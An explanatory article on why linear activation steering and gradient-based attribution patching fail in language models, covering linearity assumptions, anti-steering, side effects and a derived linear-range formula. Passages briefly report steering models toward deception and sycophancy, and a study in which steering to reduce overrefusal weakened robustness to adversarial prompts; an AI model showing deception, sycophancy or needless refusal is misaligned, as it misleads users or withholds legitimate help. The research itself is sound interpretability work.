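# Why linear activation steering and first-order interpretability tools fail in some cases

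## What do steering and gradient-based attribution do, and what do they assume?

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen point in the network while it runs. Gradient-based attribution uses derivatives to estimate how much each internal part of a network contributes to an output, rather than measuring this by experiment. Researchers apply both mainly to large language models. They use steering to control a model, for example to make it more honest or more likely to refuse harmful requests, and attribution to explain a model by locating the parts that carry out a task. Both methods treat the network as roughly linear over the change being considered, and both sometimes give weak, reversed or misleading results.

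### Activations, layers and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits in layers, usually a few dozen blocks of arithmetic that run one after another. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token in the text. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model common in this research, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

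Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so the activation at a late layer is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts. This running sum is called the residual stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe it as a central channel of communication between the model's parts, following Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

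A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a vector of length one in that space. Much research on steering starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept such as sentiment or refusal as a direction, and that more of the concept is present the further an activation lies along it. Researchers can look for such a direction by training a probe, a classifier (usually linear) that predicts a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, makes this point and uses steering to test for a causal effect.

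### Steering and the mean difference

The steering formula has one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The later layers run unchanged on h′ instead of h. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Papers differ in where they add the vector. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) adds it only at the last token, at layer 13 of a Llama-2 model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds it at every token, at layer 40, and uses a run with α = 0 as a control.

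Steering adds the product αv to the activation, so a strength α of 1.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of v. *From Behavior to Mechanism* scales v to length one, but many other studies don't rescale it. The length of αv relative to the length of the activation is easier to compare across studies. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors on medical questions, a strength of 1.5 makes αv about 17% as long as the residual-stream vector.

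The vector v is usually the mean difference, which is the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. Steering with this vector is called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Tan and colleagues build theirs from multiple-choice questions. For each question, they append the answer that shows the behaviour and record the activation at the answer token, then subtract the activation recorded the same way for the opposite answer. They average these differences over the questions. They also shuffle which answer carries the letter A, since otherwise the vector might mostly capture the difference between "A" and "B".

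Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that three pairs of examples gave these values:

| Pair | With the property | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | (−1, 1) |

The mean difference is (2, 1). Steering a new activation (1, 4) gives (2, 4.5) at strength 0.5 and (5, 6) at strength 2.

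Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding the mean difference to the "without" activations brings them closer to their partners, measured by average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. In the example, that average falls from 10.3 to 5.3. But steering moves the third pair's "without" activation from (3, 3) to (5, 4), away from its partner at (2, 4), and the squared distance rises from 2 to 9. Im and Li acknowledge that a shift that is optimal on average guarantees nothing for a single input. Their theorem also covers only distances between activations, not how steering changes the model's output.

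### Activation patching and its first-order estimate

Gradient-based attribution approximates an experiment called activation patching. In this experiment, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, replaces one activation in one run with its value from the other, and measures the change in output. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", for which the correct next word is "Mary". In the altered prompt, Mary gives the bag and the correct answer is "John". The researcher runs the altered prompt but inserts, at one layer and one token, the activation from the original run, then measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If this difference shifts towards "Mary", the inserted activation was enough to carry the information about who gave the bag.

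Each such patch needs its own run of the model, and a model has many activations. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches together from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. For each activation, it multiplies the gradient of the output measure (how fast the measure rises per unit of change in each number) by the change that the patch would make. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position.

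What the shortcut leaves out is clearest in the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Write M for the output measure, a for the activation and δ for the change. The Taylor expansion of the true effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the gradient at a, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the slopes themselves change. Attribution patching keeps g·δ and drops the rest, which is what "first-order" means. Take a single number a, a measure M = 4a − a², and a starting point of a = 0, where the slope is 4. For a change of 1 the estimate is 4 and the true effect is 3. For a change of 5 the estimate is 20 and the true effect is −5.

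The same expansion describes steering. If v has length one and δ = αv, the effect is αs + ½α²c plus higher-order terms, where s is the slope along v and c is the directional curvature. When a model runs with a steering vector, the later layers compute the full response, including the curvature. People assume linearity when they choose the vector and predict its effect, so curvature can make the result differ from their prediction. It makes an attribution patching score wrong, because that score is itself the linear approximation.

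### Four assumptions

"Steering assumes linearity" can mean at least four things: that the concept lies along one straight direction, that one direction works for all inputs, that the output changes in proportion to steering strength, and that the direction found is the one the model uses. Discussions often conflate them, partly because the linear representation hypothesis combines several. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) includes in that hypothesis both the claim that a concept's direction is universal and the claim that distance along it encodes the concept's strength. The four assumptions can fail separately, and each failure leads to a different explanation of why steering goes wrong.

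The idea that a concept lies along a straight direction is a claim about activation geometry, the shape formed by the activations a model naturally produces. The days of the week repeat, so a model might well arrange them in a circle. A straight push from Monday towards Thursday would then cut across the inside of the circle, through points that don't represent any day. *Manifold steering*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a close match between such shapes and the model's behaviour, including in a model that predicts the position of a car rolling up and down a hill. Braun concludes from the failures of CAA that adding a single vector is too simple a method for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly.

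A concept could be perfectly straight for each input and still point in different directions for different inputs, as in the table above, where the third pair differs from the other two. Gao (2026), in slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that the same vector for the same concept works on one sample and fails on the next. Variation between inputs could explain this. Tan and colleagues suggest that one source of the variation is that what a researcher labels as a single behaviour may be several separate behaviours for the model.

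Proportional response is an assumption about how the layers downstream of the push behave. The corresponding explanation for failures is response geometry, which is how the output measure changes around a given activation. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) argue for an explanation of this kind in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They define a loss, the negative log-probability of a token that signals the wanted behaviour, treat it as a function of the steering vector, and trace failures to the directions in which that loss curves most sharply.

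The residual stream is a sum, and people sometimes cite this to defend proportionality, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* shows why proportionality does not follow. A late activation is the sum of all earlier contributions, but once a researcher adds v at some layer, every later layer computes its contribution from a changed input, through nonlinear MLPs and normalisation steps. The late activation is therefore not the old one plus v or any simple function of v. The note adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense. Additive pushes often work in practice, but the note treats this as an empirical finding that the architecture does not guarantee.

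The assumption that the direction found is the one the model uses is hard to test, because a different direction can also work. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a small push αv changes the logits by αJv, where J holds the slope of every logit with respect to every number in the activation. If Jw = 0 for some nonzero vector w, then v and v + w give the same output, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. For example, if a model's output depended only on the first of two numbers, (2, 1) and (2, −50) would steer it identically.

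In one experiment, two standard methods gave sentiment vectors for Llama-3.1-8B about 123 degrees apart, yet the resulting text differed by only 0.19 standard deviations on a sentiment classifier. However, two vectors that both had very little effect would also produce a small difference. J also changes from input to input, so a w that has little effect on one prompt may matter on the next.

Under this assumption, steering may fail for two reasons. The method for finding the direction may be at fault, since using a probe's weights as v instead of the mean difference gives different results. The layer may also be at fault. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) allows for layers where information about a concept is present but not aligned with the output, so a probe finds it but a push along it has little effect. The medical study fits that description. Its errors left a weak but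 statistically reliable trace in the activations, but fixed linear pushes along that trace, using directions from mean differences and from probes, did not correct them.

### Two meanings of "local"

Arguments about these explanations rely heavily on the word "local", which has two senses. It can mean near the current activation, as in a local linear approximation, or confined to the patched component rather than the rest of the network. Nanda uses both senses when he calls activation patching "a local change", because the patch affects one isolated activation and should also be small. Zhang and Wang conclude that the main error in attribution patching does not come from local curvature, yet they rely on a smoothness condition they call local because it need hold only on the line between a and a + δ. These claims are consistent because "local" refers to the patched component in the first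 and to a range of activations in the second.

A single neuron in an MLP shows the difference. The neuron receives a number z and outputs f(z), and the rest of the network turns that output into a measure m(f(z)). The second derivative with respect to z is

m″·f′² + m′·f″

The f″ in the right-hand term is component-level curvature, a property of the neuron alone. The left-hand term comes from everything downstream of the neuron and can be large even where f″ is zero. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (r = 0.04) between component-level curvature and the curvature of the whole response. Steering has no component-level curvature because it only adds αv to the residual stream, so any curvature in the response must come from later layers.

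The linear estimate also assumes that the change is small. How small a change is depends on the rest of the residual stream, because normalisation rescales the vector before each layer uses it. Nanda found the estimate decent for patches to a single attention head's output but bad for patches to the whole residual stream. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures a layer's sensitivity with random pushes of 1% of the activation's length. The steering push in the medical study was about seventeen times that size.

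### Proportionality and control

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a forum study, describes the linear expectation as "double the push, double the effect" and observes that behaviour often keeps changing well after this proportionality fails. The linear range is the largest push for which the higher-order terms stay below a chosen fraction of the first-order term. Steering can also fail at control, meaning that the push does not produce the wanted behaviour or produces it only with unacceptable side effects. Either failure can occur without the other. A vector whose effect levels off after a strong start is not proportional but may still produce the wanted behaviour. In anti-steering, the vector lowers the wanted behaviour, so it is useless even if its effect is perfectly proportional, with each added unit of strength lowering the behaviour by the same amount.

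Whether a response looks proportional also depends on the measure. Suppose the wanted answer's logit starts 3 below that of the only alternative, and each unit of steering strength raises the difference by 2. At strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, the difference is −3, −1, 1 and 3, which is a straight line. The probability of the wanted answer follows an S-shaped curve, at 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. The model's chosen answer changes only once, between strengths 1 and 2. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends logit differences because accuracy doesn't change until an effect crosses a threshold, and probability exaggerates effects near that threshold.

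The expansion also limits what curvature can explain. For a small enough push, the effect has the same sign as the slope s. If a vector moves behaviour the wrong way even at the lowest strengths, the slope on that input is already wrong, and the problem is the direction or how it suits the input. Curvature can reverse an effect that starts out the right way, but to second order this happens only beyond a strength of 2|s|/|c|, which is 4 in the example of M = 4a − a². Telling these cases apart requires the whole curve of response against strength. Tan and colleagues reduce that curve to one number, steerability, which is the slope of a straight line fitted across seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is zero for a vector with no effect, and also for one with a large effect that is equal at strengths a and −a.

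## How does steering fail, and how often?

Steering has no single failure rate, because studies measure different kinds of failure: inputs on which steering shifts behaviour the wrong way, behaviours that barely respond, models on which a method stops working, and abilities that get worse. The rates also depend on how carefully the researchers chose the layer and the steering strength.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

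Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse steerability input by input. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of which a language model had written to test traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each dataset, they built the vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining half. For each test question, they fitted a separate steerability slope to the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, where a negative slope means anti-steering.

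Every behaviour had some inputs with negative slopes, and on several of the 40 datasets, the worst cases, almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. Where typical steerability was low, the slopes often formed two clusters, as in a dataset on preferring immediate rewards, and sometimes one cluster lay below zero. Averaging over inputs hides these failures. If a vector raises the logit difference by 3 on 55% of inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other 45%, the average gain is 0.75, so the vector seems to work.

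Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers when building the vectors, but steering still worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter or was "Yes". The favoured letter was B in a dataset about accepting correction and A in one about a model's awareness of itself. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of the variation in others remained unexplained. Correcting a model's ordinary preference for one letter would not remove the bias, because the bias affects how much steering changes the answer, not what the model prefers before steering.

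*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. Every type had a positive effect overall but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs, which is called anti-steering. Braun later linked anti-steering to disagreement among the activation differences in the training data. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that even directions separating examples very well may reverse the behaviour.

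The average effect of steering can be dependable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to seven behaviours on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tuning the layer and strength for each behaviour. Across 109 tuned settings, steering moved the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for tuning and by 12.4 points on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. It is therefore possible to predict the average effect on similar questions quite well without knowing whether steering will raise or lower the probability of the target answer on the next input.

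### Behaviours that do not respond

Steering hardly changes some behaviours. Tan and colleagues found many with a median steerability close to zero, and researchers later investigated which kinds of behaviour these are.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with mean-difference vectors at layer 15, and also simply told the same model what persona or trait to adopt. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each answer showed the behaviour:

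| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie. Their results only partly support this. When they varied the steering strength, persona archetypes reached some of the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of the order in the table. Public figures did worst in both analyses. The study also used only one layer, and Bas and Novak acknowledge that other layers might suit the behaviours that failed.

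Steering also works better for some writing styles than for others. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 stylistic preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tuned the layer and strength of each vector to express the style as strongly as possible while keeping the text coherent. Even so, some vectors produced little of the style or made the text incoherent. On both models, the ten most effective styles included bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions, and the ten least effective included rhyme, screenplay format and third-person perspective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering suits styles that affect a whole text and that models already tend to use. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but the vector changes the activations at every token.

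### New prompts and new tasks

A steering vector that works on the prompts used to build it may be weaker on others. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applying a vector built from one version of the prompts to another. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, but steering was weaker on average, particularly on Qwen.

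To see what predicted transfer, they divided the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector built in the new setting. This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. The relationship was weak, with a correlation between the ratio and the difference in behaviour of −0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen. It is still a problem for steering, because people often want to use a vector where the model would not otherwise show the behaviour.

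Steering vectors lose more of their effect when the subject changes more. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and applied them to political questions, and also did the reverse. The effect kept its intended sign in 14 of 16 combinations of model and steering direction, but was statistically clear in only nine. Among the combinations with a clear effect on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect on the new one.

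A steering effect found on multiple-choice questions can disappear in free text. Raj tested the tuned vectors for three behaviours on free-text answers, which a language model scored from 0 to 4. Sycophancy responded as intended, averaging 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Hallucination (making up facts) scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 under steering in either direction, so steering meant to reduce it slightly increased it. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and did not check the scores against human ratings, but the result matters because much of the evidence on steering comes from multiple-choice tests.

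Subbiah and colleagues also found large changes when they moved their style vectors from short general questions to writing summaries and emails. Performance dropped more on summaries than on emails. The header-based and second-person styles transferred poorly on both models, but the tweet style became stronger. The scoring also changed, from a 100-point scale to a five-point scale with a different model as judge, which may explain some of the gap.

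### Other models

The broadest test across models covers methods related to CAA, but not CAA itself. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, examined three techniques on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The techniques differ in what they do to the activations:

- DoLa adds no vector. It compares the next-token probabilities at the final layer with those computed from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has grown.
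- A task vector is an activation that the researcher records while the model reads worked examples of a task. It replaces the activation at one layer when the model later sees a question without examples.
- A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such examples. The researcher adds it to the residual stream.

So only function vectors are added vectors. But they also differ from CAA vectors, because they come from attention heads instead of a mean difference and are meant to make the model perform a task, such as giving antonyms or translating a word.

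For 11 tasks, Da Silva and colleagues measured accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt, then removed the examples and used the vector instead. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations that recovered at least a given share of the five-example accuracy:

| Share of accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, tuned | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
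| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The tuned results are optimistic because they take the best score over all the layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads tried. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations reached less than half the five-example accuracy. But tuning raised the success rate at the 90% level from 20% to 52%, so the default settings caused many of the failures in the untuned results.

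DoLa also transferred poorly, although this is weak evidence about added vectors. It raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It did not change the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, and it lowered that of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on only ten models, so the figure of 36 applies to the other two techniques.

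These results seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, who concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. In their study, the datasets that were easy to steer on Llama were mostly easy to steer on Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. However, they compared only two chat models, using one way of building vectors and a suitable layer for each model, so differences could be much larger across dozens of models with a different kind of vector. Subbiah and colleagues also found only partial agreement between their two models. Their emoji vector worked very well on Qwen but not on Llama, and the reverse was true of their onomatopoeia vector.

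### Damage to coherence and other abilities

Steering can produce the wanted behaviour but make the answer less coherent and less relevant. In Bas and Novak's study, steered answers scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted answers. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, while the two prompted models scored 78.6 and 82.4. The steered averages cover all trials. The study tested steering strengths from 1 to 20, and coherence fell steadily as strength rose. If the averages include the highest strengths, they overstate the damage that a well-tuned vector would do.

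Comparing methods over their whole range of strengths avoids this problem. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SteerScope, an evaluation suite released in October 2026. Its 15 measures cover how strongly the target concept appears in the text, side effects on language quality, other abilities and safety, and how well the effect holds up with other prompts and less training data. The paper tests 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It uses up to 500 target concepts, but only 50 for the more expensive tests.

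Every activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused larger side effects. One such method was A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts the push for each token. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across eleven side-effect measures, each rescaled to a common range. Someone who needs a very strong effect might accept those side effects. Simpler methods that involve no training, including the mean difference, generally offered a worse trade-off. Changing the activations does not always cause damage, since some weak pushes improved unrelated abilities.

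Steering often did more damage when the prompts were not in English. On the smaller Gemma model, the mean-difference vector reduced relevance by 0.27 on English prompts and by 0.61 on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It reduced fluency by 0.26 and 0.58 respectively, with both measures scored from 0 to 2. The concept score rose by 0.31 in both cases, so measuring it alone would have missed the extra damage.

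Raj handled the same trade-off by limiting the damage. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, he chose the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. With the 1-point limit, 32 combinations had no usable strength. Of the other 24, 23 still shifted the behaviour on new questions, but only nine of the 24 (37.5%) also stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. That share was 72.7% with the 3-point limit and 76.8% with the 5-point limit. Raj required the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit, so random noise could make a harmless vector fail, which he acknowledges may partly explain the low rate at 1 point.

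### Side effects that the usual checks miss

A vector can pass every test used to select it and still lower accuracy on other tasks. Raj's settings for the 3-point limit lowered accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not among the three benchmarks. With only 64 questions in the test, the drop was statistically significant in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is stronger evidence than any single result.

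Whether a test detects a side effect also depends on its prompts. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how the score for one behaviour changes as steering for another gets stronger. It steers 47 to 52 behaviours on each of three models, and uses several kinds of prompt because a side effect can appear only where the affected behaviour could occur. For example, a vector that made a model less willing to ask clarifying questions would look harmless on a test in which every question was clear.

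In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three checks: whether steering preserves general abilities, whether it preserves behaviour closely related to the target, and whether that related behaviour survives a change in the inputs. They reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that none had run the last check. Their main experiment tried to reduce overrefusal, the tendency of some models to reject harmless requests. Steering reduced overrefusal and largely passed the usual checks, including refusal of plainly harmful requests, but it made all four models tested less robust to adversarial prompts.

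An experiment on question answering shows the same pattern. Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow a passage in the prompt even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. On Qwen-7B, a mean-difference vector raised accuracy on this task from 55% to 80%. General knowledge scores and accuracy on questions without a passage each fell by 2 percentage points, but neither change was statistically significant. They also tested questions with a passage that was on a related topic but did not contain the answer, such as one about the 1996 college basketball champions for a question about 1994. On these questions, steering lowered accuracy from 25% to 4%. Across all five steering methods and four models, the drop ranged from 10 to 25 percentage points.

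The vector was meant to make the model rely more on passages, so the errors with distracting passages may come from that intended effect rather than from accidental damage to an unrelated ability. Goyal and Daumé compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, so their results do not show whether prompting the models to rely more on passages would have caused the same errors.

### Why the failure rates do not identify a cause

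These studies mostly vary several possible causes at once. Tan and colleagues' datasets differ in concept, but also in the wording of the questions and the quality of the examples. They suggest that a behaviour may be unsteerable because its dataset is small or poor, because the model does not represent it linearly, or because it is actually several behaviours, but their measurements do not distinguish between these explanations. Bas and Novak's vectors for public figures may fail because the model needs knowledge that a vector cannot supply, or because layer 15 is the wrong layer for them.

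Comparisons across models have the same weakness, because the models in Da Silva and colleagues' study differ in architecture, training data and training procedure. The researchers looked for a pattern in the number of layers, the type of attention and several other features, and found none that explained the failures. To see whether a late stage of training had caused DoLa to fail, they also compared versions of OLMo, a model with a public training history, from before and after that stage. They found no significant difference. They say they could not confirm or rule out any of their hypotheses.

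Two inputs can have the same steerability for different reasons. Tan and colleagues measure steerability as a fitted slope, which cancels any quadratic term in the response but is still affected by a cubic term. If strength α changes the logit difference by sα + kα³, the fitted slope is s + 1.75k. With s = 1 and k = −1, the slope is −0.75 and the input counts as anti-steered, although a strength of 0.5 moves it the right way. An input with s = −0.75 and no cubic term has the same slope, but even small positive strengths move it the wrong way.

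## How far can an activation be pushed before the effect stops being proportional?

The effect of a push stays proportional to its size as long as the slope of the response barely changes. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* uses this condition to derive a formula for the linear range, which needs only three derivatives of the loss at the starting activation. The range also depends on which output the researcher measures.

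### Deriving the linear range

Let L(α) be the loss at steering strength α, with a steering vector of length one. Expanding the loss to third order gives

L(α) − L(0) ≈ gα + ½cα² + ⅙tα³

where g is the slope along the vector, c is the directional curvature and t is the third derivative, which measures how fast the curvature itself changes. Write G, C and T for the absolute values of these three numbers, and a for the size of the push. The linear term then has size Ga, and the other two terms together cannot exceed Ca²/2 + Ta³/6.

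The researcher next chooses a tolerance ε, which is the largest acceptable ratio of the higher-order terms to the linear term. The forum study uses 0.5 by default. The linear range ends at the push where

Ca²/2 + Ta³/6 = εGa

Dividing by a and multiplying by 6 leaves a quadratic equation,

Ta² + 3Ca − 6εG = 0

which has one positive solution:

a = (−3C + √(9C² + 24εGT)) / 2T

If T is zero, the equation reduces to a = 2εG/C.

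If G = 1, C = 2, T = 6 and the tolerance is 0.5, the equation becomes 6a² + 6a − 3 = 0, so a is about 0.37. At a push of this size, the linear term is 0.37, the quadratic term 0.13 and the cubic term 0.05. The last two add up to 0.18, half of the linear term. The loss changes by 0.55 if both reinforce the linear term, and by only 0.18 if both oppose it. A tolerance of 0.1 shortens the range to about 0.09.

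Doubling the length of the vector multiplies G by 2, C by 4 and T by 8, which halves the range. The formula doesn't depend on how the direction was found, so a direction from a mean difference and one from a probe have the same linear range if their three derivatives are the same. The formula also applies to attribution patching, where the push is the change that the patch would make.

### Limits of the formula

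The formula adds the sizes of the quadratic and cubic terms, so it underestimates the range when the two have opposite signs and partly cancel. If the loss changes by α + α² − α³, for example, the absolute derivatives are the same as before and the formula again gives 0.37. For a positive push, the higher-order terms do not exceed half of the linear term until α reaches about 1.37, nearly four times as far. For a negative push, the two terms have the same sign, so the range does end at 0.37. Reversing a push flips the sign of the cubic term but not of the quadratic one, so if the response is cubic, the formula is exact in one direction and underestimates the range in the other.

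Real responses also have fourth-order and higher terms, which the formula leaves out. Adding a 10α⁴ term to the example would raise the loss by another 0.18 at a push of 0.37, as much as the quadratic and cubic terms combined, but the calculated range would stay the same. The forum study therefore describes the range as a bound on the quadratic and cubic terms only.

The formula is least informative when the slope is close to zero. With G = 0.01 and the other values unchanged, the linear range falls to 0.005, although a push of 1 could still change the loss by about 2. If C and T are also a hundred times smaller, the range returns to 0.37, but the same push has almost no effect. The range depends only on the ratios between the derivatives, so it doesn't indicate how large a direction's effect is. When the slope is near zero, a small error in measuring it can also change the range greatly.

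### Log-odds, probability and loss

Suppose that each unit of steering strength adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of the wanted answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. When only two answers are possible, the log-odds are the same as the logit difference. This response is a perfect straight line, but the corresponding probability and loss, −log p, both bend:

| Measure | Slope | Curvature | Third derivative |
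|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) | p(1 − p)(1 − 6p + 6p²) |
| Loss | −(1 − p) | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) |

Putting these derivatives into the formula, with a tolerance of 0.5, gives very different linear ranges for the same push:

| Starting probability | Log-odds | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No limit | 0.90 | 6.7 |
| 50% | No limit | 2.4 | 2.0 |
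| 95% | No limit | 0.90 | 0.84 |

When the wanted answer is unlikely, its probability grows almost exponentially, while the loss falls in a nearly straight line. When the answer is already likely, both level off, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and this loss cannot fall below 0. At a positive push equal to the range of 6.7, the actual change in loss differs from the linear prediction by 53%, slightly more than the tolerance allows, because the prediction ignores higher-order terms.

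Converting logits into a log-probability can make a loss curve even if every logit changes linearly with the size of the push. A curved loss is therefore not enough to show that a model's later layers respond non-linearly. This matters for Azizi and colleagues' explanation of steering failures, because some of the curvature in a loss like theirs comes from this conversion.

### A model with nothing between the push and the logits

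In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) show that, in a very simple language model, log-odds change linearly with steering strength. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a single matrix to get logits. They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that all the tokens in a context belong to one concept, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. In that data, the probability of a next token depends only on whether it belongs to the same concept as the context, and is higher if it does. The steering vector is the mean vector for contexts that belong to the target concept minus the mean vector for contexts that do not.

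Since the matrix is linear, steering adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z, apart from a constant that is the same for every token. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the contexts with the concept minus its average in the contexts without it. If p(z) is the probability before steering, the probability after steering is

p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens. The denominator cancels in a comparison of two tokens, so the log-odds of z against z′ change by α(M(z) − M(z′)). This is a straight line at every strength, with the same slope in every context.

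Suppose that a researcher steers towards happiness and that only three next tokens are possible, "joyful", "pleased" and "table", with M values of 3, 2 and 0:

| Strength | "joyful" | "pleased" | "table" | Probability of the concept | Log-odds of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% | −2.2 |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 49% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% | 91% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1% | 99% | 4.9 |

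The log-odds of "pleased" against "table" rise by exactly 2 per unit of strength, but the probability of "pleased" rises to about 50% and then falls as "joyful" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way as strength increases. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probabilities only rise, and those with the lowest M, whose probabilities only fall. A researcher who tracked only "pleased" could conclude that steering had stopped working at a strength of 2, even though the concept as a whole was still becoming more likely.

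The probability of the whole concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. Its log-odds are only roughly linear, rising by between 2.2 and 2.6 per unit of strength in the example. The slope of the log-odds is the average M of the concept's tokens minus the average M of all other tokens, with both averages weighted by the current probabilities. The slope increases in the example because steering moves probability from "pleased" to "joyful", which has a higher M.

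The average loss over the training data has a slope of exactly zero at strength 0. In the example, a small push changes the loss by −2.79 per unit of strength if the next token is "joyful", −1.79 if it is "pleased" and +0.21 if it is "table". These tokens occur 1%, 9% and 90% of the time, so the changes average to zero. That leaves a quadratic term, α²/2 times the variance of M, and the average loss rises by about 0.002 at strength 0.1 and 0.009 at strength 0.2. The formula would put the linear range of the average loss at zero, even though the loss on each token has a nonzero slope.

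Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades a model's overall performance. This follows for the average loss of a perfectly trained model, but steering can still improve performance on particular tasks, as Yang and colleagues found with weak pushes.

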